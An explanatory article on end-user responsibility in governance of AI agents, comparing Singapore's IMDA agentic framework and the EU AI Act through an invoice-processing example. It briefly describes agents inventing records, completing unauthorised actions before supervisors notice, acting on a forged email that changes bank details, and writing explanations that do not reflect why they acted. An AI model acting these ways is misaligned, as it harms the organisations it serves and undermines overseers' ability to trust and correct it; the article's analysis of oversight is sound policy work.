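# End-user responsibility and education in governance frameworks for autonomous AI agents

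## AI agents and the frameworks that govern their use

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions over several steps to reach a given goal. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and handle paperwork, often with little supervision. Governments have begun to set out who should be responsible for what agents do, and part of this work concerns end users, such as clerks, engineers and recruiters, whose employers expect them to notice when an agent goes wrong. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is an early example of official guidance with a chapter on these users.

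### What an agent is

There is no agreed definition of an agent, so IMDA describes the features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence over several steps, towards a goal that a user has defined. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of the academic literature, uses a travel example to distinguish agents from generative AI, which produces text or images on request. A generative system can write an itinerary, while an agent can also book the trip and make sure that it does not clash with other appointments.

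An agent in a wholesaler's accounts office might process suppliers' invoices that arrive by email. It reads the supplier, amount and due date from each invoice, looks for the matching purchase order, enters the bill in the ledger and prepares a payment in the company's banking software. Conventional accounting software can do much of this by fixed rules, but it handles exceptions differently. If an invoice is €300 higher than the order, a fixed-rule program stops or follows whichever branch a programmer wrote for that case. The agent works out its own next step, such as searching the mailbox for a revised quotation, looking up the delivery note or writing to the supplier. The agent is both useful and hard to govern because nobody specified that sequence beforehand. According to IMDA, most company deployments are hybrids that use fixed rules for some steps and the agent's own judgement for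 others.

In an AI agent, a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, does the planning. It has written instructions, a memory, and tools that let it read a mailbox, write to a ledger or fill in a payment form. Since May 2026, IMDA has also counted controls (access limits, automatic filters, human approvals) and a log of the agent's actions among the usual components. The model can invent things, such as a purchase order that does not exist, which engineers call hallucination. An agent can then enter the invention in the books.

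### Permitted actions and autonomy

The invoice agent's action-space and autonomy determine how much it can do. Its action-space is the range of actions it can take, based on which systems it can access and whether it can change them or only read them. Its autonomy is how much it decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on its instructions and how much people are involved.

An agent's autonomy and its action-space can vary independently. The wholesaler could let the agent read every file in the accounts department and investigate discrepancies however it likes, but give it no power to change anything, which is a lot of autonomy in a small action-space. Or the company could give the agent full power to pay through the bank, but require it to follow a written procedure and get a person's approval at each step. In IMDA's list of risk factors, the scope and reversibility of an agent's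 actions affect how much damage an error does, while autonomy and the complexity of the task affect how likely an error is. So a company that cannot make its agent more predictable can still limit the damage from its mistakes, for instance by letting it draft payments but not send them.

Computer-use agents are somewhat hard to fit into this scheme because they work through an ordinary screen and browser, so in principle they can do whatever a person at that computer could do. As a general rule of thumb for permissions, IMDA suggests that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Under this rule, a clerk who is not allowed to release payments should not be able to authorize an agent to release them.

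One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, which says it strictly limits what the agent can do. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent can access, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that fall outside it. The agent never receives salary figures or account numbers and works from reference codes instead.

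### Four levels of human involvement

IMDA distinguishes four levels at which a person can be involved in an agent's work, adapting a scheme from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Applied to the invoice agent, and supposing that the wholesaler lets it send payments as well as prepare them, they look like this:

| Level | What the person does | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|
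| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | The clerk confirms each lookup, ledger entry and payment |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps; can pause the agent or take over at any time | The agent matches invoices alone but waits before it writes to the ledger or pays |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | The agent pays routine bills and waits when one exceeds, say, €5,000 |
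| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing in advance; may audit afterwards | The agent pays everything, and an accountant samples the log each month |

The middle two levels are closer than their names suggest. In IMDA's payment examples, an agent that collaborates needs approval before making a payment, while one that "operates" needs it only above a preset amount. If that amount is zero, the two levels treat payments the same way, so an outsider can learn more from the threshold a company picks than from the label.

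An agent can also work at different levels for different tasks. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored every type of request to its internal IT helpdesk by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which include security changes. The four levels don't include barring an agent from a task, but that may be the right choice for some payments.

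### Why nobody can watch everything

IMDA regards continuous human oversight of all agent workflows as impractical at scale, although approving every step may well be the safest choice for a trial with twenty invoices. One reason is that an agent can complete an unauthorised action before a supervisor notices it. Another is the number of approvals required. If the wholesaler receives 400 invoices a day and the agent takes ten actions on each, there are 4,000 actions to approve. At 15 seconds each, that would take nearly 17 hours, a full day's work for two people, and 15 seconds is not long enough to check an invoice against an order. Reviewing every step would also take up much of the time the agent saves. Cyber Sierra, a compliance software company, reports that its agent cut the work on a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes, and a reviewer who retraced every step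 would lose much of that saving.

The overseer, the person whose job is to watch the agent and approve or refuse its actions, may also review requests less carefully as they become more frequent. One cause is alert fatigue, in which requests come so often that people stop reading them. Another is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has been reliable. A clerk who has approved 900 correct payments in a row will probably only glance at the next one.

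To limit the demands on human attention, IMDA advises companies to place approval checkpoints at high-stakes steps, at irreversible steps such as payments and deletions, and wherever the agent behaves unusually. At each checkpoint, the agent must wait for a person to allow its next action, and if that person is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. Users may add their own checkpoints, and automated monitoring covers the remaining steps.

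Limiting human review to selected checkpoints has a drawback, however. IMDA also warns that a mistake at one step can spread through the later ones. If the agent misreads an invoice at an unsupervised step, the clerk's first chance to catch the error is at the payment checkpoint. By then the ledger contains the same error, so comparing the payment with the ledger won't reveal it.

### The chain of parties

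The first version of IMDA's framework, from January 2026, showed five parties. A model developer makes the language model. A system provider builds the invoice agent on top of it, or supplies a platform for building one. Tool providers supply the connections to outside systems, here the bank and the accounting software. The wholesaler is the deploying organisation, or deployer, which puts the agent to use under its own authority. The clerk at that checkpoint is the end user. In May, IMDA split the system provider role in two, separating companies that run platforms from those that develop the finished application. One company can hold several roles. For example, a wholesaler that builds its own agent is both system provider and deployer.

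If a payment goes to the wrong account, the model may have misread a digit, the system provider may have left out a check for changed bank details, or the bank connection may have dropped a field. The wholesaler may also have set its approval threshold too high, or the clerk may have approved the payment too quickly. IMDA warns that a chain like this diffuses accountability, but holds that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable. This position is straightforward for the wholesaler, which chose the agent and can change its settings. It is harder to apply to the clerk, who may know the least about the system but be the last person able to stop the payment.

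### Guidance, law, standards and contracts

Four kinds of instrument share out duties along the chain, and they differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them.

Mondaq's *New Governance Frameworks Offer A Roadmap For Managing Risks* notes that the Singapore framework and a similar one that the World Economic Forum published in November 2025 are voluntary guidance. Ordinary law still applies, so a wholesaler whose agent pays the wrong supplier must still pay the supplier it owes.

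The EU AI Act is binding law, and member states must set penalties for violations.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, including its policies, roles, risk assessment and review. Adoption is voluntary, although a large customer may insist on it. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the requirements, but certification covers the organisation's processes and does not show that a particular agent does its tasks correctly, such as paying the right bills.

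Contract terms bind only the parties that sign them. The wholesaler's contract might require the agent's seller to log each time the agent uses a tool and to hand over the logs on request. The clerk will probably never read this contract, but it can determine whether anyone can reconstruct what the agent did. IMDA advises deployers to look for terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If a supplier's product lacks the necessary controls, IMDA suggests finding an alternative or narrowing the agent's job, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

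Raji and Bashir overstate when they call Singapore's framework the only formal one that deals specifically with agents, given the World Economic Forum's earlier document. Other official guidance has since appeared, including the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). The French, British and Spanish data protection regulators have also commented on agents, according to the *Agentic AI* pages of the law blog Inside Global Tech.

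### The Singapore framework

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, launched version 1.0 of the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presented it as an extension of a general AI framework from 2020 and as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies.

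IMDA groups its advice into four dimensions. The first is to assess and bound the risks before deployment, by deciding whether the job suits an agent and then limiting what the agent can reach. For the wholesaler, that might mean read-only access to the mailbox and no power to add new suppliers. The second is to make humans meaningfully accountable, by dividing responsibilities among teams and suppliers and choosing the checkpoints. The third is technical controls and processes, which cover testing before launch, gradual release and monitoring afterwards. Here IMDA prefers hard limits to written instructions. For example, blocking an agent's access to a payment tool is safer than instructing the agent not to use it.

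The fourth dimension is end-user responsibility. IMDA makes organisations responsible for enabling it. They should tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what the users' own duties are, and should train users who integrate agents into their work. The training should also protect tradecraft, IMDA's term for the basic working knowledge of a job. Version 1.5 expanded the point about tradecraft to include the risk that staff will no longer know how to carry out a critical process by hand when an agent fails.

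The new version also added case studies from companies such as Dayos and Terminal 3, in which the companies describe their own systems. These show that businesses can put the advice into practice, but they are weak evidence that the advice prevents harm.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sorts uses of AI by risk, banning some practices outright, imposing strict duties on high-risk uses, requiring disclosure for systems such as chatbots, and adding no specific rules for minimal-risk uses. The high-risk uses listed by the European Commission include sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing people's credit. The law took effect in stages from August 2024, but the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules came late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since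 27 July 2026, therefore postponed those rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. High-risk systems already in use on the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

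Processing invoices is not on the Commission's list, so the high-risk duties would normally not apply to the wholesaler's agent. If the company also used the agent to screen applicants for the accounts office, that use would be on the list. In either case, the wholesaler, as a deployer, must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, broadly the knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement of this duty starts.

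Both the guidance and the law place demands on the clerk, which raises three questions. What is the clerk responsible for after approving a payment that matched a ledger entry the agent had made up? What would the clerk have needed to know, about this agent and about agents in general, to catch the false entry? Once the agent has matched every invoice for three years, which parts of the job must people in the office still be able to do without it?

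## Who counts as an end user, and what each kind must be told

The clerk who approves payments and the suppliers both deal with the wholesaler's invoice agent, which emails suppliers whenever an invoice doesn't match an order. Another employee might ask the personnel department's agent how much leave she has left. IMDA counts all of these people as end users, but recommends that organisations treat them differently.

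### Two kinds of user in the Singapore framework

Some users interact with an agent that acts on behalf of an organisation, such as a customer-service or sales agent. Most of them are customers or other outsiders, although IMDA also includes the employee asking about leave. Other users, including the clerk, oversee agents or integrate them into their own work, as a programmer does with a coding assistant. The two groups are called "interacting users" and "integrating users" here.

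Whether someone is an interacting or an integrating user depends on whom the agent works for, not on whether the person is inside or outside the company. An employee who consults the personnel agent is an interacting user, in much the same position as a customer, because the agent answers on behalf of the personnel department. A programmer with a coding assistant is an integrating user, because the assistant works for the programmer, who sets its tasks and uses the results. The same person can be both kinds of user on the same day.

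IMDA emphasizes transparency for interacting users. Integrating users should receive the same information, plus education and training. IMDA explains this only by saying that different users have different information needs, but the practical reasons are fairly clear. A customer who spends four minutes asking about a late parcel can't change the agent's settings, and few companies could train their customers even if they wanted to. The customer mainly needs to know how far to rely on the answer and how to reach a person. The clerk uses the same agent every day and approves payments that may be hard to recover, so an hour of training is worth much more for the clerk.

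Overseers fit this scheme awkwardly. IMDA describes an integrating user's agent as one that acts on behalf of the user, but a customer-service agent acts for the company, not for the supervisor who watches it. The supervisor still needs training, perhaps more than the programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works.

When IMDA divides responsibilities among a company's internal teams, it uses "users" more narrowly to mean people who use an agent's output to further the organisation's goals. Their duties include using agents responsibly, attending required training, complying with usage policies and reporting faults promptly. Customers have no such list of duties, so the statement that "users are responsible" is unclear unless it specifies which users.

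### Deployers, overseers and affected persons in the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't define an end user. The nearest category is the deployer, which is any person, company or public body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal non-professional activity (Article 3 of the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), having authority means taking responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it operates in practice, and doesn't require technical control. The wholesaler is therefore a deployer even if the agent runs entirely on the servers of the company that sold it.

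According to the European Commission, employees who act under a company's instructions and control, such as a clerk, don't count as separate deployers. A company also remains the deployer when it brings in freelancers to operate the system for it.

The Act has a separate category for people who oversee high-risk systems. Article 26, which appears in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. But the invoice agent isn't high-risk, so the Act does not require the wholesaler to appoint an overseer. The clerk benefits only from the general duty to support AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf.

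Affected persons are the hardest group to define. The Act applies to them if they are in the EU, but Eduverse's text of Article 3 does not define them. The provisions that protect them suggest that they are people about whom someone makes a decision with the help of AI, and they may never have used the system themselves. The definition of AI literacy includes them among those who should understand AI's risks and opportunities, but the duty to support literacy does not extend to them. For example, a bank has to help its loan officers understand the system but has no such duty to loan applicants.

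### Where the two sets of categories diverge

| Person | Singapore framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier who exchanges emails with the invoice agent | Interacting user: information | Person dealing with an AI system: disclosure |
| Employee who asks the personnel agent about leave | Interacting user: information | The same, unless it is obvious to her that she faces an AI |
| Clerk who approves payments | Integrating user: information and training | Member of the deployer's staff: support for AI literacy |
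| Recruiter who oversees an agent that screens applicants | Integrating user: information and training | Person assigned to oversight: competence, training, authority and support |
| Applicant who never deals with that agent | No category | Affected person: notice and, for some decisions, an explanation |

IMDA groups people by how they use an agent, whereas the Act groups them mainly by who has authority over a system and who bears the consequences. The Singapore framework is therefore more useful to the clerk, whose agent is too ordinary to fall under the Act's stricter rules. The Act is more useful to the applicant, whom the Singapore framework leaves out because she doesn't use an agent.

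The difference also affects who must provide the information. In the Singapore framework, the organisation that deploys the agent is responsible for this. Under the Act, the deployer must provide some information, while the provider must ensure that people are told they are dealing with an AI.

### What users should be told

IMDA's list for interacting users includes the fact that they are dealing with an agent. The organisation should declare this in the interface at the point of interaction, not only in separate documentation. The Act has a binding equivalent in Article 50, which requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI by the first interaction at the latest, unless this is obvious, according to the text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or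 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

The European Commission adds that agents should disclose on whose behalf they are acting. An email to a supplier might therefore open by saying that it comes from an AI agent acting for the wholesaler. A statement buried in the terms and conditions isn't enough on its own. Nor is a general banner saying that the website uses AI, or the label "assistant", which could equally describe a person. If the provider can't tell in advance whether its agent will talk to people, it should build the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely.

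The exception for obvious cases is narrow, but it covers some workplaces. The examples in the European Commission's guidelines include an internal personnel or procurement assistant for properly trained staff who know that they are using AI. An untrained employee might still need the notice. Under the same guidelines, agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, including authorisation. It's not entirely clear whether an employee's training makes this label unnecessary before each payment.

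The next item on IMDA's list is what the agent may do and decide. If a supplier asks for earlier payment, it matters whether the agent can agree to a new date or only pass the request on. Article 50 doesn't require this information. The Act's closest match is the instructions for use, in which a provider states a system's intended purpose and proper use. Deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to follow them. But they are meant for the deployer, and a supplier would have no reason to see them. Even the clerk might not see them unless somebody in the company passes them on.

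IMDA also recommends that organisations explain how an agent collects, stores and uses people's data, and get explicit consent where necessary. In the EU, data protection law largely covers this, and the AI Act leaves that law in place.

Organisations should also give users a human contact who is responsible for the agent, in case it malfunctions or they disagree with a decision. This may be the most useful item for a supplier whose invoice the agent keeps rejecting, since messaging the agent again could produce another rejection. It also serves IMDA's aim, stated elsewhere in the framework, of giving users enough information to hold the organisation accountable. Article 50 does not require organisations to name a person.

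The list also covers the user's own responsibilities. IMDA's example is asking the user to "double-check all information provided by the agent". Where appropriate, organisations should also let users set their own approval limits, such as a price above which a shopping agent must ask first. These limits are a control rather than information, and for many users they are probably more useful than the reminder to check.

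The Act requires two further notices for people who are subject to a system, whether or not they use it. Under Article 26, reproduced by Eduverse, employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system on those workers in the workplace. If the wholesaler introduced such a system to evaluate its clerks, it would have to notify them regardless of their role in approving payments. Deployers must also inform people when a system on the high-risk list makes or helps make decisions about them. Both duties begin on 2 December 2027.

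### The Workday case study

One of the case studies IMDA added in version 1.5 gives an example of this kind of information. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and money to more than 11,500 organisations, uses its own agents in its finance and personnel departments. Its Recruiter Agent helps screen and evaluate candidates. Another agent schedules interviews, orientation sessions and events.

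IMDA reports that people who use these agents in tools such as Slack or Microsoft Teams see a notice that the tool runs on AI and supports only certain actions. Factsheets give more detail. The agents can review candidates against a job's requirements, summarise their profiles, remind interviewers and interviewees of appointments, and collect feedback afterwards. They can't make decisions about hiring, promotion or succession, or initiate changes to workers' records. The list of what an agent can't do is especially helpful because a recruiter who sees a ranked list of candidates might otherwise assume that the agent has rejected the people at the bottom.

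When an agent makes a recommendation in a sensitive area, such as screening, it also explains what data it considered, which factors most influenced the recommendation, and any uncertainties or risks it noted. The explanation is meant to help a recruiter judge the recommendation instead of just accepting it. Workday has also written that users must understand their own part in overseeing the technology.

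One problem with these explanations, which IMDA itself raises in its advice on oversight, is that the reasoning a language model writes out may not reflect why it acted as it did. An agent could rank a candidate low because of an unusual career path, then write a sensible paragraph about missing qualifications. A recruiter can check whether the qualifications are missing, but it is much harder to check whether the agent ranked the candidate low for that reason.

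In the case study, Workday describes its own design but gives no figures on how often recruiters read the factsheets or overrule a recommendation. The study is mostly about recruiters and doesn't cover what candidates learn about the agent's role in screening them, although candidates have the most at stake.

### A private person with an agent at home

Suppose a retired teacher installs OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal-assistant agents that people instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. She connects it to her email and lets it book her travel. The agent works for her, so she resembles an integrating user, the kind of user IMDA wants trained. But all of IMDA's training advice is for organisations, and she is acting on her own, so she has to choose the agent, set its limits and supervise it herself.

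This would be less of a problem if the software were safe by default. In a case study on OpenClaw, IMDA warns that the developers launched the platform with limited security controls and that its default settings are permissive. IMDA advises against installing it on a main personal device that contains sensitive data, or leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. This advice would also help the teacher, but it appears in guidance for companies, which she is unlikely to read.

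The AI Act imposes no deployer's duties on her either, because her use is purely personal. The European Commission points out that the provider's duties still apply, so an agent that writes to a hotel for her should still identify itself as an AI. Open-source systems must also comply with this rule, but it doesn't apply to the makers of free, open-source components that are not complete AI systems. If she assembles her agent from such components, it may be hard to say who is responsible for the disclosure.

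If she starts using the agent to run a small tutoring business, she would become a deployer, because the European Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings regular economic benefit. She would then have to support the AI literacy of her staff and anyone else operating the agent on her behalf. If she works alone, there may be no such people, and on a literal reading the Act still wouldn't require anyone to teach her.

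For home users, safe default settings matter more than training duties. A provider can make an agent ask before it spends money or deletes anything, which protects people who have never read a guide to agents.

### An employee who sets up an agent for colleagues

Ant International, a payments company, has been trying out a tool that lets staff design their own agents. As IMDA describes it, an employee states a goal in plain language, and the tool drafts a step-by-step procedure that the employee can read and revise. Once the employee confirms it, the tool turns the procedure into code. Compliance officers and other specialists can draft or review these procedures without being programmers.

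In one example, a hacked computer connects outwards to the attacker, and a security employee may not have a fixed method for finding such connections. The tool can propose one based on file names, file locations and the addresses that computers are contacting. The finished agent also checks its own work, for instance by putting the same question to other language models. It notifies the user when a check fails and it has to retry, and it stops after a set number of failures.

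The employee who designed this agent knows a good deal about it, but a colleague who takes it over six months later may not know which signs of an attack it looks for, or which ones the designer left out. Both are integrating users in IMDA's terms, but the designer has also become something like a supplier. IMDA gives product teams the job of educating users about responsible use, but the product team that built the tool may never have seen the agent the employee made with it. It makes sense for the designer to do that job for the agent, by writing down what it can do, what it doesn't check and whom to ask about it.

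Under the AI Act, the designer is neither a provider nor a deployer as long as she acts for her employer, though her employer may well be both. According to the European Commission, a company that develops an interactive AI system in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider.

Her choices can also have larger legal consequences for the company. Under Article 25, in the text from Eduverse, a deployer takes on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system in a way that makes it high-risk. For example, a manager might take a general-purpose agent that the company bought to summarise documents and set it up to rank job applicants. From December 2027, the company could then be responsible for technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal conformity assessment. If the manager told only his team, the company might not even know that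 the agent's use had changed. Companies that let staff build agents therefore need to teach those staff which uses to clear with someone first.

### A person refused a loan by an agent she never used

A woman applies for a loan through a paper form at her bank. An agent collects her records, assesses her credit and recommends a refusal, which a loan officer approves. The officer is an integrating user, but the applicant isn't a user of any kind, so IMDA's advice about what to tell people doesn't cover her. IMDA does treat biased or unfair actions as one of the main risks of agents, and mentions grants and hiring as examples, but it relies on testing and oversight of the agent to protect people in her position.

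Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI, doesn't help her either, because it covers only direct interaction. The European Commission excludes decision-support systems that work in the background without interacting with the person. She depends instead on the rules for high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's credit. These rules will require the bank to tell her that it uses such a system, but only from December 2027. The Process Excellence Network's *EU AI Act 2026* notes that the amendment that postponed these rules didn't change the date for Article 50. For 16 months, therefore, the Act requires the bank's chatbot to identify itself as AI but doesn't require the bank to disclose the agent behind a refusal.

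Article 86 of the Act also gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can also complain to a market surveillance authority, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*.

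People can use the right to an explanation only if they know there is something to explain, so notice has to come first. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that consumers can't challenge mistakes or discrimination if they can't see why a system decided against them. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

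The explanation may take some work to produce when an agent is involved. The loan officer knows that the agent recommended a refusal, but may not know that it relied on an old address or confused the applicant with someone else. An honest account of the agent's role would have to include the steps that led to its recommendation, so the bank needs usable logs.

### Does "double-check all information" inform anyone?

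IMDA's example of a user's responsibility is probably familiar to anyone who has used a chatbot. The warning is true and easy to provide, and it may be news to a customer who assumes that a company's official agent must be right. But it is too general to help much, because users can't tell from it which answers are likely to be wrong or where to find the right ones.

A customer who asks an airline's agent about refunds could look up the airline's published terms, but she may have asked the agent because she couldn't follow them. If the agent misstates her own booking, the only other record may be one she can't see. A supplier can easily check a single payment date, but the clerk, who depends on the agent for hundreds of invoices, would have to redo the job by hand to check everything. The warning also concerns only information, so checking what the agent wrote will not restore a booking it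 has already cancelled.

The European Commission warns that repeated notices can cause "banner blindness", in which people stop noticing messages they see all the time, and recommends fitting notices to the context. It considers one prominent notice usually enough, but more reminders may be necessary where mistakes are more serious, as with financial or health advice, or where people need to stay in control of an agent's actions.

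The official case for notices still rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Disclosure under Article 50 is meant partly to keep people from relying too much on AI and to help them adjust their trust. Neither the European Commission nor IMDA backs its advice on notices with an experiment showing that notices do this. Such an experiment would have to test whether people become more doubtful about wrong answers in particular, because a warning, or an agent's own statement that it is unsure, helps only if they do. Suppose that an agent gives 90 right answers out of 100, and a warning leads users to reject 20 answers more or less at random. On average, they will reject 18 right answers and only 2 wrong ones.

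This is an argument for specific warnings. If a customer reads "This agent can't see orders placed today, so check your order page before cancelling", she knows what to do and where to do it. IMDA's framework describes company practices that are better models than its own example. At PwC Singapore, specialists check an agent's draft reports for accuracy, completeness and use of established methods, and company guidance makes clear that the text is a first draft. Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands in plain language, including any side effects, before a programmer approves them. For a database backup, for instance, it states where it will save the file and that the original data will stay unchanged, so the programmer can compare this with what she wanted.

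A simple test of a notice is what a reasonable user would do differently after reading it. If the user would do nothing differently, or has no means of doing what it asks, the notice mainly protects the organisation by creating a record that it gave a warning. That record may or may not help the organisation in a legal dispute. Telling users what the agent tends to get wrong and giving them a person to call is more informative than a blanket instruction to check everything.

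## What a user can fairly be held responsible for

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent reads a forged email that seems to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates the supplier's record, matches the next invoice to its purchase order and prepares a payment of €18,400. The approval screen shows the clerk the correct supplier name, amount and order number, but it doesn't show that the bank account has changed. She approves the payment, and the money goes to a thief.

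### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A colleague who says that the clerk "was responsible" could mean several things. Responsibility for a task is a job that someone has before anything goes wrong, such as checking payments against orders. Accountability means having to answer for the outcome, by explaining what happened and why one acted as one did. Legal liability means having to pay for the loss or accept a punishment. In this case they fall on different people:

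| Party | Task beforehand | What they must explain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Check each payment against the order | Why she approved it | Probably not the clerk |
| Finance manager | Set the agent's permissions and the contents of the approval screen | Why the agent could change bank details without a separate check | Probably not the manager |
| Wholesaler | Choose the agent and organise its supervision | Why the supplier has not received its money | Still owes the supplier €18,400 |
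| Agent's seller | Build and test the agent | Why the agent trusted an email | Depends on the contract and the law |

The clerk did her task because the payment matched the order, but she still has to explain why she approved it. The wholesaler owes the supplier the money whether or not anyone in the office was careless, and can then try to recover it from the bank, the thief or the agent's seller.

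Employment law often protects staff from paying for honest mistakes. German labour courts, for instance, generally don't make employees pay for slight negligence, and they divide the loss between employer and employee when the negligence is more serious but not gross. An employer can still discipline an employee or pass her over for promotion, even if she pays none of the loss.

### User duties in the Singapore framework

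IMDA gives users inside an organisation four duties: ethical and responsible use, training, compliance with policy and prompt reporting of faults. All four were already in the January version of its framework. IMDA presents the list as an example of how a company might divide up the work, so companies are free to adapt it.

All four duties concern the user's conduct rather than the outcome, so the clerk could have met every one of them on the day she approved the €18,400. A company can easily verify whether she attended the training and reported the fault, but "responsible usage" is much vaguer. If the company never defines it, a manager could decide after the theft that a responsible user would have noticed the new account. With a rule such as "phone the supplier on a known number whenever its bank details change", the clerk would know what to do and the company could check whether she did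 it.

In the same illustration, IMDA gives most of the relevant decisions to people other than the user. Senior managers decide what the company may use agents for and what data the agents can reach. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, and cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and stage trial attacks. Under this division, those teams were mainly responsible for anticipating the forged email.

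IMDA says that deploying organisations and overseers remain accountable, which goes further than its list of duties, and its chapter on end users extends this accountability to users. IMDA doesn't say what a user who has fulfilled all four duties still has to answer for. The table above suggests one reading, in which the clerk explains her approval and the company answers for everything that made the approval a poor safeguard.

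Record-keeping can obscure this division of responsibility. IMDA recommends linking each agent's digital identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, so that the organisation can trace who is accountable for it. If the company links the agent to the clerk only because she logs in every morning, its records will list her as accountable for an agent whose limits she never set.

PwC Singapore avoids this problem in its report-drafting system, at least on paper. A "use case owner" remains accountable for the responsible use of the system and for ensuring suitable human oversight. The team that built the system monitors changes to the underlying model, so the specialists who check the drafts don't have to work out whether an update has made the drafts less reliable.

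### The argument for user responsibility

The case for making users answer for their agents rests on five claims:

1. The user sets the agent's goal and its permissions.
2. The user knows the circumstances in which the agent works.
3. The user benefits from the agent's work.
4. The user can intervene if the agent goes wrong.
5. Anyone with this much control, knowledge and benefit should answer for the result.

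The last claim is widely accepted for other tools and for human assistants, so the argument mostly depends on whether the other four are true of a particular user.

**Goals and permissions.** A programmer who tells a coding assistant what to build and which folders it may change sets its goal and permissions. The clerk sets neither, because the company chose the goal and her manager set the permissions. Even a user who chooses the goal leaves the method to the agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study, distinguishes "goal autonomy", which stays with the human user, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has.

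The provider may also have fixed important settings, such as how readily the agent asks for confirmation. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent from an outside developer may tolerate risks that its user would not, and that the user can't easily detect or correct the difference. A user who can only switch such an agent on or off decides only whether to use it. It seems fair to hold her responsible for that decision if she was free to make it.

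Users usually know the circumstances of their own work better than anyone else in the supply chain. The clerk may know that a supplier has banked in Utrecht for 20 years, and so would find a new account in another country odd. But she also needs to know how the agent tends to fail, and other people hold much of that knowledge. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while users know how they will use the models but may not know the limitations.

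The information doesn't reach the user for several reasons. Companies may keep it confidential, or may not realise that they have created a risk. Some risks also arise only when components from different companies work together. For example, even if a model reads emails accurately and accounting software updates records accurately, connecting them without a check on the sender creates a risk. Reed and colleagues mostly use "users" to mean regulated firms such as banks. If a bank with its own compliance department lacks this knowledge, a clerk is even less likely to have it.

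**Benefit.** The wholesaler saves staff time and keeps the savings. The clerk may enjoy having less dull work, or she may get more invoices to approve for the same pay. Benefit is therefore a good reason for the wholesaler to bear the loss, but a weak one for the clerk to. It also justifies making someone pay rather than blaming them, since a person can profit from an arrangement without having done anything wrong.

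A user's responsibility depends partly on whether they had a real chance to intervene. A clerk can stop a payment that an agent drafts and holds for approval, but can't review dozens of changes a minute before the agent builds on them. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that people should therefore do part of their overseeing in advance, by setting the conditions under which the agent acts. They reason that approving every action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth having, while reviewing overall patterns comes too late for harms that are visible only in hindsight. Overseeing in advance moves the burden back to whoever sets the agent's goals and permissions, which in most offices isn't the clerk.

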